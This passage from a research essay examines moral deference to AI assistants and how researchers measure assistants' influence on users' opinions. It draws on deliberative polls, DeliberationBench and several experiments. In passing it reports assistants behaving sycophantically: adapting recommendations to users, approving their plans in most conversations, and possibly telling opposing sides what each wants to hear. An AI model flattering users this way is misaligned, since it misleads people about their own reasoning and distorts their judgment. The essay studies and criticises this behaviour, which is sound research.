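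Hills and Enoch are closer than they first seem. Hills accepts that some people should find someone who can tell them what to do. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to notice it. Jones thinks he should take the word of women who recognise it better. Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* allows that it might almost always be right to defer when not deferring would have bad consequences, but holds that it would still have been better to know without deferring. Sliwa, as Hills reports, thinks much of the oddness of moral deference comes from badly chosen examples. Some involve people who don't know that killing the innocent is wrong, and their ignorance is the troubling part. Others concern disputed questions such as eating meat, where nobody should expect to find a reliable adviser, and where trusting testimony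 would be just as doubtful if the question were equally disputed but not moral.

Knutzen argues that how a person keeps a moral belief matters more than how she got it. Someone can rely on another person's word for 20 years about how far Arctic foxes range. But if after 20 years he still believes that hunting them to extinction is wrong only because someone said so, he has failed to make the belief his own. A student who accepts his professor's conclusion and later works out the reasons has done nothing wrong. On this account, even if the user's 55 came from deference, whether she has a problem depends on whether she goes on to think about it.

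### An adviser with no track record in ethics

Hills's and McGrath's arguments apply to an AI almost unchanged, since they don't assume the adviser is unreliable. Even an assistant that was always right would leave its users without understanding if it gave them only verdicts. But most assistants will explain themselves when asked, and Hills counts talking a problem through as an exercise of moral understanding. Her objection therefore applies to users who read only the verdict, but not to those who argue the problem through with the assistant.

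Knutzen's argument also applies to AI assistants, perhaps more strongly. He thinks people should defer at the outset only when a matter is urgent, and the user had no deadline for deciding what she thinks about animals. Because she can always ask the assistant again, she may never need to work out the reasons herself.

Enoch's argument depends much more on the adviser. It requires a reasonable belief that the adviser is more likely to be right, and for an AI on contested moral questions nobody has a figure comparable to the aunt's 80%. *Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez‑López and Rueda, 2023) argues that some AI systems could qualify as moral experts, and suggests that people can identify experts by how often they answer moral questions correctly or by how well the people who took their advice are doing. Checking the answers requires already knowing them, which is possible for questions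 that almost everyone agrees on, such as whether it is wrong to cause pointless suffering. But two assistants could both get all of those right and still disagree about medical experiments on pigs. The paper's own example of an artificial expert, a proposed assistant called SocrAI, avoids part of this problem because it would mainly help users reason for themselves, so they would have less need to trust its conclusions.

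The lack of a track record is not a reason for the user to stick with 40, however. Hills points out that worries about reliability and disagreement in ethics also apply to one's own judgment. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, explain the oddness of moral deference by comparing it to deferring to an equal, someone as well placed to judge as oneself. If the assistant is roughly her equal, she has some reason to move toward its opinion but no good reason to adopt it outright.

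### When trust in an AI's judgment is warranted

Better evidence about assistants could make the question easier. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), one writer's personal account of how AI might help people find out what is true, treats both too little and too much trust in AI as dangers. The writer thinks AI could be very helpful for moral deliberation, for example by showing people the realistic consequences of a principle or the factual disagreements behind a moral disagreement.

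The post proposes several ways to find out whether AI systems deserve trust. The systems could build a track record on important real-world questions. Independent evaluators could publish reports on how truthful the systems are, including whether they contradict themselves when talking to different audiences or become evasive on topics where their developer has something to gain. Researchers could test whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after talking to an AI about it. They could also compare how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades people of anything. Groups with different political views could each train a truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems come to agree.

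Several of these tests require known correct answers, so they would work for vaccine safety but not for most of ethics. Checking for contradictions does not require them. If an assistant rated the claim about animal suffering at 80 when a vegetarian asked and 30 when a farmer asked, users would know to discount both ratings. But an assistant that gave everyone the same rating could still be wrong.

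The test of separately trained systems doesn't need an answer key either, and in this test convergence is a reason for trust. If assistants built by people who disagreed about animals all ended up near 80, each verdict would make the others more credible, much as the independent source raised the person's confidence from 73% to 91%. The effect would be smaller the more the assistants had been trained on the same books and websites.

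## The view that influence should be judged by its process

Suppose two users both move from 40 to 55 in their agreement with a claim about animal suffering after talking to an assistant. One heard the best arguments on each side, and the other heard only arguments for the claim. People who hold the third view think only the second user has grounds for complaint, even though the two ratings are identical. They judge agreement with an assistant by whether people could endorse the process that produced it if they knew how it worked.

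Judging influence by its process is appealing in ethics because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A pig farmer and a vegetarian will not agree on whether users should end up near 20 or near 80, but they might agree that every user should hear both sides and have time to think. The view also explains what went wrong for the user who reasoned well from a one-sided selection of arguments, since she would probably object if she learned what the assistant had left out.

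To apply this view, someone has to name a process that assistants should resemble. One group of researchers has chosen the deliberative poll.

### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they had more information and had thought more about the subject than respondents to ordinary polls often have.

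*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in April 1994 on the subject of crime. Interviewers surveyed 869 people, and 301 of them came to Manchester for a weekend, for which they were paid £50 plus expenses. They spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours questioning experts and two hours questioning MPs from the three main parties, then answered the same questionnaire again. The organisers assigned people to groups at random, so participants met a wider range of opinion than most would among their friends, and trained moderators helped ensure that competing arguments were heard.

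The process can succeed without changing anyone's mind. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* quotes an argument that views that survive serious deliberation deserve more weight than they had before, because people have tested them against opposing arguments. The same should hold for views discussed with an assistant. A user who talked the question through and stayed at 40 may have gained as much as one who moved to 55.

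### Do participants change their minds because they learn?

A deliberative poll is a good model only if participants change their minds for good reasons. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell could check this with a questionnaire that had 49 items on crime policy and eight true-or-false questions of fact, such as whether British courts could sentence a murderer to death (they could not). If learning changed people's opinions, the participants who learned the most should have changed the most, whereas group pressure should have moved people toward the views of whichever group they joined. Researchers who run these polls have since reported that participants typically learn a great deal, and that their changes of opinion seem related to this learning.

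A positive result on this test still leaves room for doubt. Someone who pays close attention all weekend will probably learn more facts and hear more of what her neighbours think, so her test score could rise even if she is following them. Knowledge can also make a person surer of the opinion she already has. The eight questions, half of them about British politics in general, cover little of what someone might learn about crime. A participant who changed her mind after a neighbour described a burglary would have learned something that none of the questions measured.

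The Manchester poll also had no randomly assigned control group, so Luskin and colleagues call it a quasi-experiment. A later poll in New Haven, Connecticut, dealt with part of this problem by having different participants discuss two local subjects, an airport and revenue sharing, in a different order. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, reports that participants who had discussed revenue sharing by half-time had changed their opinions on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it had not changed theirs at all. So the discussion mattered, not just attendance, though the result doesn't show what about the discussion changed people's opinions.

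Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, examined why participants in a deliberative poll changed their opinions. In 2009, 348 citizens from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. Compared with a control group of 729, they became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate and more favourable to the EU. Sanders tested five explanations: that the people who attended were unusual, that they had gained political knowledge, that the discussions were good, that small groups had pressed their members to conform, and that others at the event, such as experts and politicians, had swayed them. He found none of the five satisfactory, and different factors seemed to affect different people.

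His results don't rule out learning, since he had to rely on what participants said about the event and could not observe most of their conversations. But they make it harder to treat a deliberative poll as a model of reasoned change. The shift toward the EU is especially hard to explain that way, because the EU itself was not one of the two subjects. A weekend at a hotel with friendly people from other member states, at the EU's expense, might make someone warmer to the EU without giving her any reasons.

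*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) has better data on the conversations, recording who said what to whom and how good the arguments were in each small group at a nationally representative event. Well-justified arguments that participants addressed directly to one another consistently predicted changes of opinion. Westwood concludes that persuasion between individuals, rather than gains in knowledge, drives most of the change. This counts against the knowledge-gain test more than against the polls, because a person who changes her mind after hearing a neighbour's good argument, and recognising it as good, has learned from reasons even if she can't answer any more factual questions than before.

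Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied 116 online discussion groups from a 2021 event with American colleges. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements for how far each supported a proposal, how well the speaker justified it, and whether it added anything new. Groups whose members spoke more favourably of a proposal moved further toward it, and the link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications. New points made no detectable difference. People who said nothing about a proposal also moved with their group, though less, so hearing the others may have been enough to change their views. Goyal and colleagues caution that they can't establish cause, since a briefing booklet might have changed people's minds before they spoke. Listeners might also defer more readily to speakers who sound well prepared.

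### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these polls as a standard for AI assistants. If conversations with an assistant change people's opinions in much the same way as a deliberative poll does, the paper treats this as initial evidence that the assistant's influence is legitimate. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which way users' opinions should move, as long as they accept the poll as a fair process.

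The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls. Three of these, held between 2019 and 2022 under the name *America in One Room*, covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. More than half of the proposals came from the fourth, the American part of a 2023 forum on AI chatbots that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta. Each poll had between 393 and 962 American participants and had already measured how far average opinion moved on each proposal.

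The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each of them one of 12 topics. Participants rated the proposals on that topic from 0 to 10, chatted with an assistant, and rated them again. The assistant was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1, assigned at random, and participants didn't know which. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic. The rest formed a control group that talked to the assistant about travel, to measure how much opinions move when people chat about something else.

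The researchers wanted to see how the models behave by default, so in the policy conversations they gave them only one standing instruction, not to reveal their name or maker. The researchers encouraged participants to explore their own views and to treat the assistant as a discussion partner. On average, these conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average change in an individual's rating, up or down, was 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages include ordinary variation in people's ratings, so they overstate the assistants' effect.

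For the main test, the researchers compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the conversations too. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), so chance alone would rarely produce one as strong. It also held within groups of participants who shared a party or a starting opinion. These p-values don't measure the strength of the association, which Hewitt and colleagues show in a chart but don't state in the text. They point out that random error in both the polls and the experiment makes the link look weaker than it is.

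In the control group they found no such association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), and they conclude that discussing the topic produced the match. This is probably right, but the comparison is a little weak because the control group was a third the size of the other group. The standard errors of its averages were about 1.7 times as large, so a real association would have been harder to detect.

The six assistants did not differ significantly in their influence. When the researchers tested the 12 topics separately, they found a difference on only one, targets for cutting emissions (p = 0.01). With 12 independent tests, at least one result that extreme would turn up by chance about 11% of the time. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most counts. If people had changed their views mainly because an assistant impressed them, one might expect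 DeepSeek's model to have had more influence. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each assistant, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

Finding that different assistants influence users in similar ways would partly reassure a user who worries, as Cohen did about Oxford, that her view depends on an accident, but not one who worries that all the assistants make the same mistakes.

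### A difference in spread

The conversations matched the polls only in part. In the polls, participants' opinions moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling by 0.13 points. After the conversations with assistants, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the conversations (a rise of 0.03, p = 0.71).

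Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may explain the rise in spread. In a deliberative poll, a Republican meets Democrats who tell her that she is wrong, whereas an assistant may tell people in both parties what they want to hear. The rise itself is uncertain. Ratings were significantly more spread out after the conversations than before (p < 0.01), but the increase didn't differ significantly from the change among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07).

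The narrower spread of answers in the polls is also hard to interpret. Goyal and colleagues compared participants in the 2023 chatbot forum, in all four countries it covered, with people who only answered its survey twice. On a typical question, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 9.3% among participants and by 5.8% among the others. In a similar forum in 2022, it fell by 4.0% among participants and by 6.8% among the others. Some of the agreement that people credit to deliberation may therefore come from answering the same questions a second time.

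Goyal and colleagues think it is more revealing to ask whether participants change places in how strongly they support a proposal. They compare pairs of participants and check whether the one who supported the proposal more before the event still did afterwards. On a typical question in the 2023 forum, this was true of about 66% of pairs among those who deliberated and about 69% among those who did not. The difference is small, but it appeared on 41 of the 44 questions. It suggests that deliberation does more than pull everyone toward the middle, although confusion would also make people change places. Hewitt and colleagues did not report this measure for their conversations.

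### Same direction, different mechanism

The main result of DeliberationBench is compatible with pure deference. Suppose that none of the users weighed any arguments, and each moved part of the way toward the assistant's stance. Language models learn from a lot of the same expert writing that goes into briefing materials, so their stances would often lie in the direction in which the polls had moved people. Average opinion would then shift much as it did in the polls.

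A correlation can also hide a steady push in one direction. If polls moved average support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1, and conversations with an assistant moved it by 0, +1 and +2, the correlation would be perfect even though the conversations left support for every proposal one point higher than the polls did.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a matching direction does not imply a matching mechanism. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a plain-language defence of the benchmark, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model makes people's beliefs more accurate and whether it represents different viewpoints fairly. They also warn against training models to match the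 polls, and do not claim that a perfect correlation would be ideal. They would be concerned by a correlation of zero, and especially by a negative one. Such a result can be a reason to investigate, but a positive correlation doesn't prove that the model's influence is sound.

Kroner Dale and colleagues also ask readers to assume that opinions in the polls change mainly because of good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. Sanders could not confirm this. Westwood's and Goyal's findings give it more support, but only if participants judged the arguments for themselves. Kroner Dale and colleagues also assume that another random sample of citizens would have changed their opinions in roughly the same way.

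Someone also has to write the briefing materials. In 1994 the newspaper *The Independent* drafted them with help from the Kettering Foundation, an American organisation that promotes public discussion. The farmer and the vegetarian who agreed to hear both sides might disagree again over whether a booklet on animal suffering should include slaughterhouse photographs. Hewitt and colleagues concede that no process is free of bias, and that Western liberal democracies shaped this one, so people from Confucian or communitarian traditions may not share its idea of good influence. Still, it is easier to inspect a booklet that everyone receives than thousands of private conversations.

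An assistant might also do better than a poll, because it could tell a user about research that came out after the briefing booklet, and she might rightly move the other way. Hewitt and colleagues agree that penalising a model for this would be wrong, and they left out subjects such as immigration because too much had changed since the polls. They propose examining large divergences one at a time, and worry most about any that would benefit the company that makes the model.

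The method has an advantage for moral questions, because organisers could hold a deliberative poll on animal suffering without knowing the right answer. But the poll would only show which way the average participant moved. A rise in the average would be weak evidence of whether a particular user should have gone from 40 to 55, since she may have started with better or worse reasons than most participants.

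### Assistants that ask questions

Another approach is to build the good process into the assistant. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Koralus contrasts two ways of changing a person's mind. Rhetoric changes it for some practical purpose, whether or not this helps them find the truth. Philosophy, as Socrates practised it, raises questions that they answer using their own judgment. Koralus thinks recommendation systems have already automated rhetoric, and he wants AI developers to automate philosophy.

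He illustrates the difference with a standard example. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at her watch justifies her belief about the time. At noon her watch shows twelve, but, unknown to her, it is broken. When asked whether she knows that it is noon, most people say no, and many of them then give up their definition of knowledge. Somebody else asked the question, but the change of mind is still their own, because their judgment about the case produced it.

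Koralus calls the goal erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). A person has reached it when no question in an appropriate range would change her judgment if she considered it. She has to respond to these questions when they come up, but she doesn't have to consider them all, which would be impossible. Koralus gives the example of a hungry person who usually orders fish and vegetables, and would still choose them after careful thought. If a delivery app shows him what is most popular in his area, he may order that instead for fear of missing out. The app has then led him to a choice he would not stand by on reflection, without lying to him or removing any options.

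His model for the assistant is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student knows the main positions and has faced the main questions but does not try to win her over. A beginner may not even be able to tell what the tutor thinks, and the two can end up disagreeing without either having failed. Such an assistant might ask the user at 40 whether an animal's pain would matter less if the animal forgot it within the hour, and whether she would say the same of a person. It would not matter whether she finished near the assistant's own stance.

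Koralus also wants to keep judgment decentralised. In science and in markets, he argues, many people learn and adapt separately, so people in one place can notice a mistake made in another. An assistant that a company or government controls centrally could shape everyone's decisions in the same way. He proposes that communities of inquirers develop their own sets of important questions, and that users choose among these sets, own their assistants and keep their conversations private.

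He recognises that the choice of questions can steer people too, that the tutor's own view guides this choice, and that a manipulator can imitate a philosopher. He answers that the assistant must itself be seeking the truth, but users can't easily check this. Letting users choose the questions makes them less dependent on one company, but a farmer and a vegetarian might each choose questions that never challenge their own side. Both could then hold stable views that one unfamiliar question would upset.

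Koralus describes the features such a system would need but does not report testing one. He cites Costello and colleagues as an early sign that the goal is realistic. They found in 2024 that talking with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But their AI argued against the theories, so the experiment was closer to persuasion than to a tutorial.

Researchers could test his idea on moral questions without an answer key. They could randomly assign people to a questioning assistant or an ordinary one, then some weeks later give everyone a serious argument that neither assistant had raised. If the questioning had worked, fewer users of that assistant should need to change their minds than users of the ordinary one. They would also have to check that these users could still recognise a good objection, since a person who ignores every argument would have very stable opinions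 too.

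## How to measure movement toward the assistant

Researchers have to measure how far the user moved toward the assistant before they can debate why she went from 40 to 55. The example so far has assumed that the assistant's stance is 80. With a real assistant, researchers have to estimate the stance, and an error in that estimate carries over into everything they calculate from it.

### Finding the assistant's stance

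The obvious way to measure an assistant's opinion is to ask it the user's question and request a rating from 0 to 100. Researchers should ask many times, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. They should also vary the wording, sometimes reversing the claim. Suppose the assistant rates its agreement with "Animal suffering matters as much as human suffering" at 80 and with "Human suffering matters more than animal suffering" at 70. The second rating converts to 30 on the first scale. The average is 55, which describes neither answer, so it would be better to conclude that this assistant tends to agree with whatever statement it gets and has no steady stance for a user to move toward.

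An assistant's answer to a direct question can be the wrong reference point for measuring movement, even if that answer never varies. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Some of them discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first. Asked directly, the model gave the charity all £97 in all 20 attempts. In its conversations with participants, it named an amount about 64% of the time, and the average was about £37. Human advisers who named an amount suggested £36. A participant who planned to give £25 and ended up giving £31 would have moved 8% of the way to £97, but half of the way to £37.

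Researchers also need to know what the assistant told the user. They can ask several people to read its messages, without seeing the user's ratings, and mark where it seems to stand on the user's scale. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did a simpler version of this in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They instructed GPT-4o to argue for one side of each of 50 controversial questions, and two of the researchers labelled which side its arguments took. Their labels matched the intended side every time. Deciding whether a message belongs at 65 or 80 is harder than telling which side it is on, so raters will disagree more.

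A user may read the assistant's stance differently from the raters. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 Americans short AI messages about factual claims and matters of opinion. After each message, participants had to say which side the AI had taken, and they got it wrong in 9.8% of trials. People who were less sure of their own view before the message misread the AI more often. If someone thinks that an assistant at 80 is arguing for 20 and lowers her rating, she is following it as she understands it, but researchers would record that she resisted it. Participants seemed to move away from the AI's stance in 19.3% of all trials, and in only 12.2% when Wu and colleagues went by the stance that participants thought it had.

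### Shift and gap closure

Once researchers have a stance, they can compare the user's shift with the distance between her and the assistant:

gap closure = (after − before) / (stance − before)

The user shifted by 15 points and the gap was 80 − 40 = 40, so her gap closure is 15/40, or 0.375. A gap closure of 0 means she stayed where she was, and 1 means she adopted the assistant's stance. The figure is above 1 if a user moves past that stance and negative if she moves away from it. Researchers who study how people take advice call the same ratio the weight of advice.

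Gap closure allows a fair comparison between users who started at different distances from the assistant, but it doesn't show how far each user moved. A user who went from 70 to 73.75 would also score 0.375, though her opinion shifted only a quarter as much. It is best to report both the shift and the gap closure.

The ratio is unreliable when a user starts close to the assistant. Someone who begins at 78 and ends at 70 has moved 8 points, which is ordinary variation. But her initial gap was only 2 points, so her gap closure is −8/2, or −4. Averaging her score with the first user's 0.375 gives about −1.8, as though both had moved far away from the assistant. For a user who starts at exactly 80, the ratio is undefined because the gap is zero.

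Researchers usually deal with this by leaving out people with small gaps and capping extreme ratios. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which compares the weight people give to advice from AI systems and from a human expert, does both in one of its analyses. It drops cases where the gap was under five units, then sets any remaining ratio below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Raising negative ratios to 0 can exaggerate movement toward the assistant. Suppose two users each start 10 points from the assistant's opinion and move 5 points at random, one toward it and one away. Their ratios are 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly average to zero. If the researchers raise the negative ratio to 0, the average becomes 0.25, and the users seem to have closed a quarter of the gap.

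The main estimate in the same paper avoids most of this problem by fitting a single weight to all users, chosen to minimize the squared errors when predicting each user's shift from their gap. This equals an average of the individual ratios in which each ratio counts in proportion to the square of its gap. The two users above had gaps of 40 and 2, so their ratios count in the proportion 1,600 to 4. The combined figure is 0.364, and the person who started at 78 barely affects it. The paper limits this weight to between 0 and 1 too, but only after the random movements have had a chance to cancel out.

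Wu and colleagues measured movement without using the assistant's exact position. Their participants rated each claim on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not rest at 50, so everyone had to lean one way. A switch happens when the second rating is on the other side of 50 from the first. Shift is the number of points the rating moved, positive if toward the AI's side and negative if away from it. The user who went from 40 to 55 with an assistant that supported the claim has switched, with a shift of +15. A user who went from 60 to 75 has the same shift but no switch.

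Wu's measure avoids the trouble with small gaps because it involves no division. However, it treats an assistant at 55 the same as one at 95. If a user at 90 talks to an assistant at 70 and comes down to 80, she has moved halfway to its opinion, but Wu's measure would give her a shift of −10 because she and the assistant were on the same side and she became less sure.

Wu and colleagues used these measures to test how a message's style affects people. Some messages contained one cited source and one fact, while others contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. They also wrote each message in three tones: hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral, and very confident ("Undoubtedly"). Each participant saw 24 messages, half about factual claims and half about opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds.

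More detail increased the shift toward the AI by about 3.7 points. The average shift was 10.6 points for hesitant messages, 15.6 for neutral ones and 13.2 for very confident ones. Neutral messages also made people more likely to switch sides than hesitant ones did, but very confident messages had no clear effect on switching. Recording only whether people switched would therefore have missed the larger shift that very confident messages produced compared with hesitant ones.

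Participants moved an average of 10.9 points on opinions and 15.4 on facts. Moral and philosophical claims belong with the opinions, though many of the Reddit statements are probably more casual than a claim about animal suffering. Participants read a single message and could not reply, so the figures are weak evidence of how far people would move in a twenty-minute conversation.

### Drift toward the middle

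Someone whose first answer is extreme will tend to give a less extreme answer the second time, even if nothing happens in between. Some people who answer 10 mean it, but others would usually answer 25 and had just read something annoying about vegetarians or moved the slider too far. When they answer again, the second group returns to its usual answer, so the average for everyone who first answered 10 rises.

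The size of this drift depends on how well first answers predict second ones. In the study of sacrificial dilemmas by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the correlation between the two was .66. Suppose the same figure applies to animal suffering, the average rating is 50, and ratings are equally spread out both times. People who start at 10, 40 points below the average, should then end up 0.66 × 40 = 26 points below it, at about 24. People who start at 90 should end up at about 76. If they had all talked with an assistant whose stance is 60 between the two ratings, the first group would seem to have closed 27% of the gap to its stance and the second 45%, even if the assistant had no influence on them.

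A moderate assistant therefore looks more persuasive than it is. An extreme one can look less persuasive, because people who start at 10 would seem to move away from an assistant at 5. The correlation of .66 comes from ratings made about a week apart. It would probably be higher for people who answer twice in one sitting, because they will often remember what they said. With a correlation of .9, users who start at 10 would end at 14, closing 8% of the gap. The user in the running example started at 40, close to the middle, so even with a correlation of .66, drift would account for only about 3 of her 15 points.

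Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for a rating twice before the conversation and averaging the two. They can also compare the users with people who gave the same first answer but never talked to the assistant. In Wu's opinion task, half of the AI messages supported the participant's first view and half opposed it. Drift toward the middle looked like resisting the AI when the message was supportive and like following it when the message was opposed, so most of the drift should have cancelled out of the average.

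### Thinking without the assistant

Unlike drift, simply thinking about animals may move most people in the same direction, so researchers have to subtract its effect. For example, if people start at 40, write down their thoughts for twenty minutes without an assistant, and end at 48 on average, then only about 7 of the 15 points gained by users who go from 40 to 55 with an assistant are due to the assistant. Their gap closure falls from 0.375 to 7/40, or 0.175. This subtraction works for the average of a group, not for any one user.

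The right comparison group depends on what researchers want to know. Suppose people discuss animals with an assistant. Comparing them with people who chatted about an unrelated subject, like travel in DeliberationBench, doesn't separate the assistant's effect from the effect of thinking about animals. That requires a comparison group that also thinks about animals, but without the assistant. Opinions could shift more with the assistant than in the first group but no more than in the second, and both results would be correct.

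Wu and colleagues did not include a control group without an AI message. The missing control group does limited harm to the opinion results, for the same reason that drift does. It matters more for the factual claims, because the AI always gave the correct answer. The share of participants on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, but some participants might have corrected themselves just by thinking again.

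### When the assistant does the moving

Suppose a user's stance moves from 30 to 34 while the assistant's moves from 70 to 55. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 21, with the user contributing 4 points of the change and the assistant 15. Someone who compared only the gaps would see that nearly half of the distance had disappeared and might wrongly conclude that the assistant is very persuasive. The user's gap closure is 4/40, or 0.1, when measured against the assistant's first stance, and 4/25, or 0.16, when measured against its last. Both measures are valid, but a researcher should say which one she used and report the assistant's movement next to it.

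This pattern appeared in an experiment by Jiang and colleagues with 266 Americans. Each participant got one of the 50 questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group debated the question for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. A second group did the same with a version that was also given their age, occupation, general opinions and reasons for their view. A third group read and thought about one opposing statement written by the model, and could search the web. Afterwards the participants rated the question again. The researchers got the model's final stance by giving it the conversation and asking it for a rating.

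On a five-point scale, the average gap between the participants' stances and the ordinary chatbot's fell from 3.46 to 1.71. The chatbot's stance changed by 1.19 points on average and the participants' by 0.87. But participants who only read a statement changed by 0.75, so debating a chatbot added just 0.12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.48). With the personalised chatbot, the participants changed by 0.93 and the chatbot by 1.48.

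Jiang and colleagues also counted which side had closed the gap. In 89 of the 166 debates the gap narrowed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did. In 8 both contributed equally, and in another 8 the two sides passed each other. The gap did not narrow in the remaining 25.

The paper's summary, "Human opinions barely shifted", is a little too strong. The figures for people are absolute changes, which count moves up and down the same. If one participant moves a point toward the chatbot and another a point away, the average absolute change is 1, but the average shift is 0. So the 0.75 in the reading group may be mostly random fluctuation, and the experiment can't show how far that group moved toward the opposing side. The groups were also small, with just over 80 people in each, and the extra change from debating could plausibly have been anywhere from about −0.2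 to nearly 0.5 points. Jiang and colleagues collected the ratings on a nine-point scale and compressed them to five, which would hide some small movements. They give their final sample as 259 people, but the three groups add up to 249.

The model's larger movement is also hard to interpret, because it was instructed to oppose the participant and began almost as far from them as the scale allows, so it had little room to move except closer. If GPT-4o's ordinary opinion on school tracking was moderate, some of its movement may have been a return to that opinion as it followed its instructions less closely. Still, the experiment shows that a shrinking gap can't be used to measure how much a person has changed.

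The donation experiment suggests that assistants accommodate their users without any such instructions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended £97 in isolation but about £37 in conversation, and Maier and colleagues think it lowered the amount because it adopted the user's perspective. It openly or implicitly approved of the participant's plans in 87% of its conversations, while human advisers did so in 47% of theirs, and it never openly challenged anyone.

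### Opinions and decisions

A user's rating has no consequences for her. She might mark 55 because she now believes it, because the conversation was pleasant and it seems rude not to budge, or because she guessed that the researchers expected a change.

To give the decision consequences, Maier and colleagues told participants that if they won the lottery, the researchers would pay out the £97 exactly as they had decided. About 150 people discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, about 150 discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. After exclusions, the study had 572 participants, including those who acted as advisers.

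Participants rated the AI's advice 5.0 for how convincing it was, compared with 3.5 for the human advice, and found it more rational and more trustworthy. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that neither kind of advice changed what people did.

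The statistics only partly support this conclusion. For the AI versus a human adviser, the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is moderate evidence of no difference. For the AI versus no advice, the ratio was only 2.4. The AI could still have lowered average donations by as much as £10 or raised them by £1. Individual donations could also have changed a good deal without affecting the average, if some rose and others fell. Conversations with the AI averaged only four minutes, and a small chance of winning £97 is a weak incentive.

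Even so, researchers who study moral opinions could borrow the method by asking the user to split a prize between herself and an animal charity, before and after the conversation. If her rating rose by 15 points but her donation stayed the same, they would have reason to question what the increase meant. The new rating could still be accurate, because she may believe that animal suffering matters more than she used to think and still prefer to keep the money, as people often do even with beliefs they have held for years.

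### Asking users whether they were influenced

Asking people how far the assistant changed their minds is much cheaper but less reliable, because they can't observe what they would have thought without it. A user who reports "quite a lot" is estimating the difference between her present opinion and one she never had. People who wrote with an opinionated autocomplete were often unaware that it had influenced them.

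People both overestimate and underestimate how much an AI has changed their opinions. Participants in the donation study said that the AI had changed their minds more than the human advisers had (2.9 compared with 2.4), but their donations did not differ significantly. In the debates, participants underestimated the change. The gap between them and the ordinary chatbot closed by 1.77 points on the five-point scale, about 44% of its range, but their ratings of how similar the two sides were at the start and at the end implied a closing of 2.32 points on a nine-point scale, or 29% of its range. Researchers could correct for the error if it always ran in one direction. Since it doesn't, a user's report is better evidence of how she felt about the conversation than of how much her opinion changed.

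### What conversation logs can add

In all of these experiments, a researcher chose the question people discussed. Logs of ordinary conversations show what people choose to bring to an assistant, and how they ask. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe", without the researchers reading the conversations themselves.

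One of these scales, which Sharma and colleagues call value judgment distortion potential, comes close to measuring deference on moral questions. It rates how far a user hands over moral judgments to the AI. A user who sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps the final say would count as mild, one who regularly asks it who is right and wrong as moderate, and one who writes something like "I only trust your ethical guidance" as severe. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative guess, that would mean at least 10,000 severe cases daily.

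In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked directly for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom argued with the answer. Most wanted a judgment on their own behaviour or on someone in their lives, often a romantic partner. Few philosophical experiments study questions like these. If these are typical of the moral questions people leave to an assistant, a debate about GPS trackers is a poor guide to where deference happens.

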